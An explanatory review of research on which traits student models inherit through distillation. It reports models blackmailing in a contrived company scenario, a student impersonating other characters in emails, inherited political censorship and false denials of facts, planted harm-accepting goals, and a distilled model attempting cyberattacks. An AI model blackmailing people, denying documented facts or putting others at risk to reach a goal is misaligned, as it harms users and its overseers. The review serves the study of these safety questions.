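The student might also have learned from the answers to identify as Gemma, and then behaved as its pretraining text describes Gemma. Students sometimes take on a teacher's identity. In *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, an OLMo base model called itself Claude in 2.8% of its answers after training on human-written responses and in 52.8% after training on responses from Claude Sonnet 4. Responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little such effect. Conmy tested whether identifying as Gemma explained the student's distress by removing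 every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student no longer identified as Gemma but showed just as much distress.

In the Gemini experiment, by contrast, negative emotion barely depended on which model wrote the answers. Both experiments used prompts from Olmo's data and the same kind of test, but with different teachers and students, and Gemma 3 27B is a teacher that produces unusually distressed text.

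The teacher for blackmail was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed almost every time in a version of the contrived company scenario that gives the model a goal in conflict with the company's. Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model from Nvidia, blackmailed in 4.7% of runs before distillation and 25.8% afterwards. The rate after distillation was between 21% and 31% in each of three training runs. A Qwen3.5 9B base model trained on answers from the same teacher blackmailed at most 1% of the time.

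Conmy at first suspected that the Qwen student lacked the skill to use tools, but the Qwen and Nemotron students both used them inconsistently and engaged with the scenario. In one run the Qwen student labelled the compromising emails "Personal—Ignore" and sent a single warning about the company's strategy, whereas Nemotron considered using the emails as leverage even in runs where it decided against it. Distillation may therefore have strengthened a tendency Nemotron already had. A third student, Llama 3.2 3B, was too small to follow the scenario, and in one version of the test it wrote up to 80 emails in the names of the other characters.

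The third trait was censorship of Chinese politics. Qwen3.5 9B often refuses questions about subjects such as Tiananmen or the Uyghurs, or repeats the claims of state media. Conmy counted how many documented facts a model actively denied when answering 90 such questions. The Qwen base model already showed some of this censorship, so the student was a Llama 3.2 3B base model. A filter searched the 20,000 training examples for sensitive material about China and flagged only four. After training without those four, the student still denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1% before.

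These traits arose in ordinary training, so there is no earlier version of the teacher from which to calculate a transfer ratio. A rough substitute is the share of the original gap between student and teacher that distillation closes:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Teacher's rate | Student before | Student after | Share of gap closed |
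|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Super | about 100% | 4.7% | 25.8% | 0.22 |
| False denials | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.2 3B base | 44% | 1% | 35% | 0.79 |

The figure for denials is more striking but harder to interpret. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so it may deny few facts because it seldom takes a position. Some of the rise could come from learning to answer directly, since a model with 3 billion weights will get some answers wrong regardless of its teacher. The training data may also be less neutral than the filter suggests. Conmy mentions early follow-up work by Helena Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente which suggests that answers about politics in general might carry the trait.

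### Deleting answers and replacing them

Conmy then tried to remove the traits by changing the data. Deleting the 844 prompts (about 4%) that seemed to involve role-play left Nemotron's blackmail rate almost unchanged at 26.2%. When Conmy kept the prompts but replaced Gemma's answers with ones from the Qwen3.5 9B chat model, which blackmails only 2% of the time, the rate fell to 8.7%, undoing about four fifths of the increase. Engels and Nanda had found the same pattern in Gemini, and it evidently doesn't depend on Google's models or training methods.

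Deletion was even less useful against the false denials, because the filter found almost nothing to delete. Conmy instead wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the 20,000. When the answers came from the censored Qwen teacher, the student denied 48% of the facts, slightly more than the teacher itself did. When they came from Gemma 3 27B, the student denied about 5%.

The 660 new, honest answers about China made up only about 3% of the data, yet they largely determined how the student behaved on the test. But the test was also about China, and Conmy compares such repairs to a game of whack-a-mole. If the student picked up a broader deference to official accounts, it might still show that deference on other subjects. A developer also has to know about a trait before writing prompts to correct it.

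Paraphrasing the teacher's answers is a less effective fix than replacing them. Tang and Yen (2026) tested this across model families in *Imprinting*, using a planted trait. They trained one copy of Qwen3 32B to accept a risk of harm to people when this helped it reach a goal, and another to avoid such risks. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the questions that all their teachers could answer correctly and trained smaller chat models on the correct answers.

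In a test that made models choose between a goal and people's safety, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher chose safety 28% of the time, and the Granite student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose it 52% of the time. The teachers chose safety 25% and 56% of the time, so about three quarters of the difference between them passed to a different model family. Teachers built on a Mistral model had weaker and less consistent effects, and almost no effect on Granite students.

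Tang and Yen next had each of three small models paraphrase the answers before the students were trained on them. The difference between the two teachers' students remained in all nine combinations of paraphraser and student. The paraphrasers also added tendencies of their own. A Qwen2.5 student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers became 18.6 percentage points more likely than the untrained model to choose safety when Granite paraphrased them and 14.5 points less likely when Ministral did.

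Preference training after distillation didn't remove the difference either. It raised the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student from 28% to 66% and the unaltered teacher's student from 45% to 73%. Replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unaltered teacher's made students more cautious, with no significant loss of accuracy. Unlike a paraphrase, a new answer from another model doesn't keep the teacher's choice of what to include and how to argue for it.

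Rosser and colleagues studied Conmy's problem in November 2026, using data with planted preferences and a clean counterpart for every suspect answer. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of their study, reports that swapping in the clean answers generally worked better than deleting the suspect ones. Random swaps also helped, so some of the benefit comes from adding any clean data. The teacher and student in the study were the same Gemma model.

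### DeepSeek's censorship and CTGT's finance model

A study published in the same month as Conmy's appears to reach the opposite conclusion about Chinese censorship. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports that the student became better at finance but acquired none of the censorship.

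The teacher almost certainly censors. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a separate test of 19 models, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% of those involving well-founded criticism of China, the largest drop of any model. Some users suspect that DeepSeek's online service, rather than the model, does most of the censoring. CTGT avoided the service by running the published weights on its own computers.

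To separate censorship of China from general caution, the researchers wrote 152 pairs of questions. Each pair has one question about a sensitive Chinese subject and one about a similar event elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how fully it dealt with the facts. The censorship score is 100 minus their average, and the matched gap is the difference between the two questions:

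$$\text{matched gap} = \text{censorship score}_{\text{China}} - \text{censorship score}_{\text{control}}$$

DeepSeek's answer about the Great Leap Forward blamed bad weather and mismanagement and gave no death toll. The judges scored it 35, 30, 40 and 8, an average of 28.25, which gives a censorship score of 71.75. Its answer about the Holodomor named Stalin and forced collectivisation. The judges scored that answer 72, 90, 90 and 74, which gives a censorship score of 18.5. The matched gap for this pair is the difference between the two censorship scores, 53.25. The table gives the averages for the 76 pairs on core political subjects.

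| Model | China questions | Control questions | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

The student's gap did not differ significantly from the untrained model's. CTGT's chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, reports in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that the judges' scores correlated closely with 96 human ratings (0.948).

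The other 76 pairs concern politically significant economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at banks in Henan province. They are closer to the student's training but are a weaker test, because the teacher censors these subjects less. The teacher's gap over all 152 pairs was 32.02, which implies about 19 for the economic pairs alone. GPT-OSS-120B's gap on the economic pairs was already about 7 before training and hardly changed.

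The last row of CTGT's results weakens the study as evidence about inheritance. The researchers trained a second copy of GPT-OSS-120B the same way, but with corrections from the copy itself instead of from DeepSeek. In every run, this copy did as well at finance as DeepSeek's student. The student's improvement at finance therefore doesn't show that it inherited much from DeepSeek, and a method that passes on little of the teacher would not be expected to pass on its censorship.

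The company also has an interest in the outcome because it sells distilled models to financial firms, although Semafor reports that these don't use Chinese models. Semafor adds that the study tested only one teacher-student pair and didn't include requests that would trigger general safety rules. The result therefore doesn't show whether a student would keep refusing dangerous requests.

### Why the results differ

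The most obvious difference is in the training data. Conmy's students learned from 20,000 complete answers to prompts of many kinds. CTGT's student practised finance problems it had got wrong. The researchers inserted a hint at its first mistake and trained it on about the next 100 tokens. According to *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an account of the study by the software vendor Penligent, DeepSeek wrote only the hint and the student wrote the continuation itself, although CTGT also describes training on "DeepSeek's continuations" in its report. Penligent counts 176 examples of this kind and 181 written solutions.

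Several readers of Gorlla's post objected that nobody should expect political censorship to pass through finance problems. Someone replied that the point was to test whether the censorship would pass through unrelated material. If the data had included Chinese politics, the student could have learned the censorship by direct imitation.

A few hundred examples are too few to show whether natural traits pass between model families. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how planted traits grow with the amount of unrelated data. Students of a teacher made to behave maliciously gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2% for a control. Transfer between model families was noisier but still detectable.

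A narrow subject alone probably doesn't explain CTGT's result. Tang and Yen's data contained only correct answers to science and reasoning questions, and the students' attitude to harm still changed a great deal. But the teacher had written those answers in full. When the researchers had the students write the text and used the teacher only to score it, the difference between the two teachers' students shrank from 23 points to 9 in Granite, and from 28 to 7 in Qwen2.5. CTGT trained its student in the same way, on-policy, and with far fewer examples, so any effect could have been too small to notice.

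The students' earlier training differed too. Conmy's Llama student was a base model with no settled way of answering political questions, so it may have adopted the first one it was trained on. GPT-OSS-120B had already been trained to answer them as an assistant, and a little training on finance did not change how it did so. A student's starting model may also explain why one distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, built on an uncensored Llama model, states falsehoods on politically sensitive Chinese subjects significantly less often than R1 does. But assistant training can't be a general defence against inherited traits, because Nemotron was already a chat model when it learned to blackmail more often, and Tang and Yen's students were all chat models.

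The two measures of censorship could also give different results for the same student. Suppose a student denies 35% of documented facts about China and 35% of documented facts about everywhere else. Conmy's measure would be 35%, far above the untrained model's 1%, while CTGT's matched gap would be about zero. Conmy asked only about China, so the result can't distinguish censorship from a general tendency to deny facts. CTGT's measure would miss a student that had become equally evasive about all governments.

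Test results can also depend on the language of the questions. Conmy found that MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, was surprisingly honest about Chinese politics in English but much more censored when asked the same questions in Chinese. A student of such a teacher could pass a test given in English and still have inherited the censorship.

Gorlla plans to test a Chinese teacher with a student built on Qwen, the pairing he thinks is most likely to pass on censorship. A quicker check would be to put CTGT's published question pairs to Conmy's Llama student, one of the trained models Conmy has released. This would show whether the student avoids the truth about China in particular or is unreliable about history in general.

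## Safety tests of released distilled models

CTGT tested what a DeepSeek model passes on by training its own student on a few hundred finance examples. DeepSeek used far more data, about 800,000 samples, to train the six smaller distilled models it released along with R1 in January 2025. Four are built on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama models, and they range from 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Anyone can download them, and several groups have tested them for censorship and safety.

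### R1's censorship in its students

Naseh and colleagues gave all six students the 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored. Each student censored roughly 15 to 30 of them, from 0.15% for the 70-billion-weight Llama student to 0.30% for the 32-billion-weight Qwen student.

R1's own rate on this list is 100% because the researchers kept only prompts that it censored. This selection could exaggerate the contrast with its students, which lost nearly all of the censorship, but R1 also censored heavily in a separate test with new questions. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored every question on 66 subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86.

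In the few remaining cases, the students usually wrote some reasoning first, which R1 normally skips when it censors. Most of these cases concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. One student, asked how questions about Tiananmen Square affect "virtual citizen credits", introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then refused with the same sentence R1 uses. Naseh and colleagues think that a few censored answers may have got into the distillation data. R1's habit of skipping its reasoning might explain why there weren't more, since answers without reasoning are of little use for teaching reasoning.

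The students' low censorship rates come only from English prompts. When the researchers gave R1 translated prompts, it censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The researchers also counted only refusals and stock answers, so they could have missed false answers that the students gave in their own words.

### Thirty censored examples

A small amount of data would have been enough to pass the censorship on. Naseh and colleagues added up to 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples that other researchers had assembled for distillation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, a chat model, on each mixture for five passes, then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan. The model gave censored answers to 82.0% of the questions when the mixture included 10 stock answers, and to 95.5% when it included 30.

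Choosing ten examples that covered different sides of the subject raised the first figure by only five questions, to 84.5%. Replacing the stock answers with a single fixed refusal had a much larger effect. Ten examples with that refusal produced 98.5% censorship, a higher rate than 30 examples with R1's stock answers. The researchers suggest that one repeated sentence was easier for the student model to memorise.

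Ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the change. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the student scored 84.6% with no censored examples and 81.2% with 30. But it scored 81.0% with just one, so the drop may only be variation between training runs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its score rose from 41.9% to 43.4%.

The censorship spread beyond Taiwan. As the number of censored examples grew, the student censored more questions on ten other sensitive Chinese subjects. It also answered more biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning first, so it had learned the form of R1's censored answers as well as their content.

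DeepSeek's training data can't have contained many such examples, or its students would probably censor far more. It's harder to say how many would have been enough, because the experiment didn't vary the size of the dataset and so can't show whether the number of examples or their share matters. Thirty examples made up about 3% of the experimental data, but the same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would be about 23,000.

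Ordinary safety refusals may be harder to preserve than a model's behaviour on questions about Taiwan. Taiwan is an easy subject for a model to recognise because most questions about it contain the word, while harmful requests have no such word in common. In the o1-mini experiment, answers to 28,190 harmful prompts did not make any of the three students safer.

### R1's students and harmful requests

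Researchers at the telecommunications company China Unicom tested the same six students for safety in Chinese (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). They compared each student with the "Instruct" version of the Qwen or Llama model it was built from, which Alibaba or Meta had trained to act as an assistant. One part of the test used multiple-choice questions to measure how well a model identified risky content. The other part asked the model risky questions and counted its refusals and harmful answers. The table shows the Instruct model's score before the arrow and the student's after it.

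| Model family and size | Risky content identified | Questions refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
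| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

On average, the students identified risky content 2.17 percentage points less often and refused 1.29 points less often, but they gave harmful answers 2.45 points less often. Refusals and harmful answers can fall together because a model can respond to a risky question without refusing or saying anything harmful. The smallest student accounts for more than half of the average fall in harmful answers. The two larger Qwen students went from giving no harmful answers to giving a few.

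R1's own scores help show what the students might have inherited. The published results give one average for the six students and another for all seven models including R1, so R1's scores can be found by subtraction. R1 scored 7 × 73.63 − 6 × 74.00, or about 71%, on identifying risky content. The same calculation gives a refusal rate of about 68% and a harmful-answer rate of about 0.7%.

R1 therefore refused more often than any of the other twelve models, but its students didn't acquire that caution. Four of them refused less often than their Instruct counterparts. The students may have acquired R1's weakness at identifying risky content, since the student counterparts of the three strongest Instruct models scored 5 to 10 points lower than those models, closer to R1's 71%. Training on a large amount of reasoning from any teacher might have had the same effect, but this couldn't be checked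 because R1 was the only teacher.

The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues treat the Instruct models as the students' starting points, but DeepSeek lists base models, which have had no assistant training, as the starting points for all the students except the largest. If that list is right, five of the six comparisons are between two ways of turning a base model into an assistant, one with Alibaba's or Meta's safety training and the other with R1's answers, rather than between a model before and after distillation. The students would then have gained their refusal rates of about 60% mostly from DeepSeek's data, rather than fallen to them from a higher rate.

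All six students were worse than the Instruct models at identifying discrimination, which the average scores don't show. The 7-billion-weight Qwen student scored 36.1%, compared with 61.5% for its Instruct counterpart. Some other categories, such as inciting separatism, follow Chinese political rules. Answering more freely about Taiwan, which helped students in the censorship test, could lower their scores in these categories.

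Zhang and colleagues further fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with written reasoning. Average identification of risky content rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, refusals rose from 59.4% to 66.9% and harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. All three results were better than the Instruct models' averages. Reasoning scores fell only slightly, by at most 3.1 points in mathematics and 4.1 in programming, and some improved.

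English-language tests give conflicting results on how safe R1's students are. *The dark deep side of DeepSeek* (2025) tested the 8-billion-weight Llama student before trying to weaken its safety through fine-tuning. The model refused all the harmful requests except two about preparing chemicals. Its written reasoning still contained some harmful material, which a user can read even when the final answer is a refusal. In the study of risky reasoning patterns, Zhang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-weight Qwen student gave harmful answers to 60% of 50 questions.

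The two students started from different models and answered different questions, so it isn't clear which difference matters more. Results for R1 itself vary even more widely. It refused about two thirds of the risky questions in the China Unicom researchers' own test, but they cite another by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which it gave harmful answers to all 50 prompts. The difference between these two results is far larger than the gap between any student and its Instruct counterpart.

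### The dispute over illicit distillation

DeepSeek was entitled to distil R1, its own model, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused it and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) asserts that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". It argues that American companies build systems to stop people using AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that a model trained on harvested answers is unlikely to keep those protections. The announcement cites no safety test of a distilled model. A Frontier Model Forum brief published the same day similarly claims that such models learn "little, if any, of the safety training" of their teachers.

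Anthropic has a stake in the answer because the accused companies are its competitors and it supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argues in its announcement that distillation makes Chinese progress look like evidence that those limits have failed. None of this makes the claim false, but it is a reason to want independent measurements.

The claim has also narrowed. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) stated that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to models that unauthorised companies distil. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) stated only that companies have "in practice" released such models without safeguards to match their abilities. The October claim is about what companies released rather than what distillation does to a student model, so it could be true even if distillation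 passed on every one of Claude's refusals and the company then trained them away.

The September claim is true by definition for some of Claude's safeguards, because they include classifiers, which are separate programs that block certain requests and answers. A student model could only learn to imitate the classifiers' effects, and a company collecting training data would probably discard blocked answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether a student learns the refusals that come from Claude's own weights.

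The student models probably learned little about refusing from the data collected. Anthropic reports that the three companies mainly sought data on reasoning, programming, data analysis and tool use. Requests for these tasks rarely call for a refusal, and training on the answers could even weaken a student's existing tendency to refuse.

Dangerous skills may transfer more easily than refusals. Anthropic's September report describes the company's own research, in which a distilled model became more useful for dangerous biological or cyber work even though the training exchanges contained little about those subjects, but it gives no figures. The finding is plausible if student models mainly learn general ways of working and apply them to knowledge they already have.

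In its February accusation, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. A company can thus give a student a trait that its teacher doesn't have, by asking the teacher for answers that show the trait and training the student on them.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry argues that the charges "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The reply doesn't address whether the Chinese models have adequate safeguards.

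### Independent tests of Kimi K3

Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, have tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) or from carrying out offensive operations in a simulation. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

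This supports the October version of Anthropic's claim, at least for cyberattacks. It doesn't show that Kimi K3 refuses less than the American models would have, because the institutes switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. CAISI, the American institute, separately reported security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's models. Those findings, too, describe the released models and don't show where the faults came from.

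Kimi K3's weaker results may stem from Claude's safeguards. In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. If Claude's safeguards block answers about cyberattacks, a model distilled from Claude can't learn from those answers. It would then lack the skill but still attempt whatever a user asked.

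Anthropic describes a case that fits this explanation, in which Zhipu, another Chinese company, tried to collect cyber skills from Claude Fable and gave up after the model's safeguards made the data worse. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A teacher model's safeguards can evidently limit what a distiller takes, but the distiller can look for a teacher with weaker ones.

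Kimi K3's behaviour may also depend on where it runs. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested it on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning and the company's filter switched on, and on another host that ran the published weights with neither. Because the host, the filter and the reasoning all changed together, any difference between the two sets of results could be due to any of them.

### Why a low refusal rate doesn't reveal its cause

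Suppose a released model refuses 30% of harmful requests and its alleged teacher refuses 95%. These two rates alone don't establish that distillation failed to pass on the teacher's caution, or that it destroyed the student's own. The invented figures below show three histories that would all produce the same released model.

| What happened | Before distillation | After distillation | After later training |
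|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation had no effect | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Distillation weakened refusals | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Distillation strengthened refusals, and later training weakened them | 10% | 50% | 30% |

A safety test of the released model gives only the figure in the last column. The transfer ratio depends on the change between the first two columns, and outsiders usually have neither of those figures. There was confusion about the right baseline even for the models distilled from R1, although their teacher and starting models are public.

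Training after distillation can have a large effect. The China Unicom researchers raised the refusal rate of models distilled from R1 by 7.6 points with about 50,000 examples, and Perplexity removed R1's political censorship with 40,000 prompts. A company can add refusals after distillation, leave them out, or train them away. Weak safeguards in a Chinese model may therefore reflect its developer's priorities more than the effects of distilling from Claude.

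It may also be impossible to tell which teacher a trait came from. A joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from the NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) lists 12 models from four companies as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The list can't be accurate for the original R1, because it includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released months after R1. The agencies list even more models for Moonshot, and allege that its Kimi K3 learned from a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data. If K3 refuses less than Claude does, the cause might be one of the other teachers or the mixture of them.

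To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of the same base model with and without the harvested answers, keep the rest of the training the same, and test refusals at each stage. Moonshot or DeepSeek could do this with their own data. Anthropic could do a smaller version, since it has already distilled models for its own research. Those models' refusal rates before and after distillation would be better evidence for Anthropic's September claim than any test of Kimi K3.
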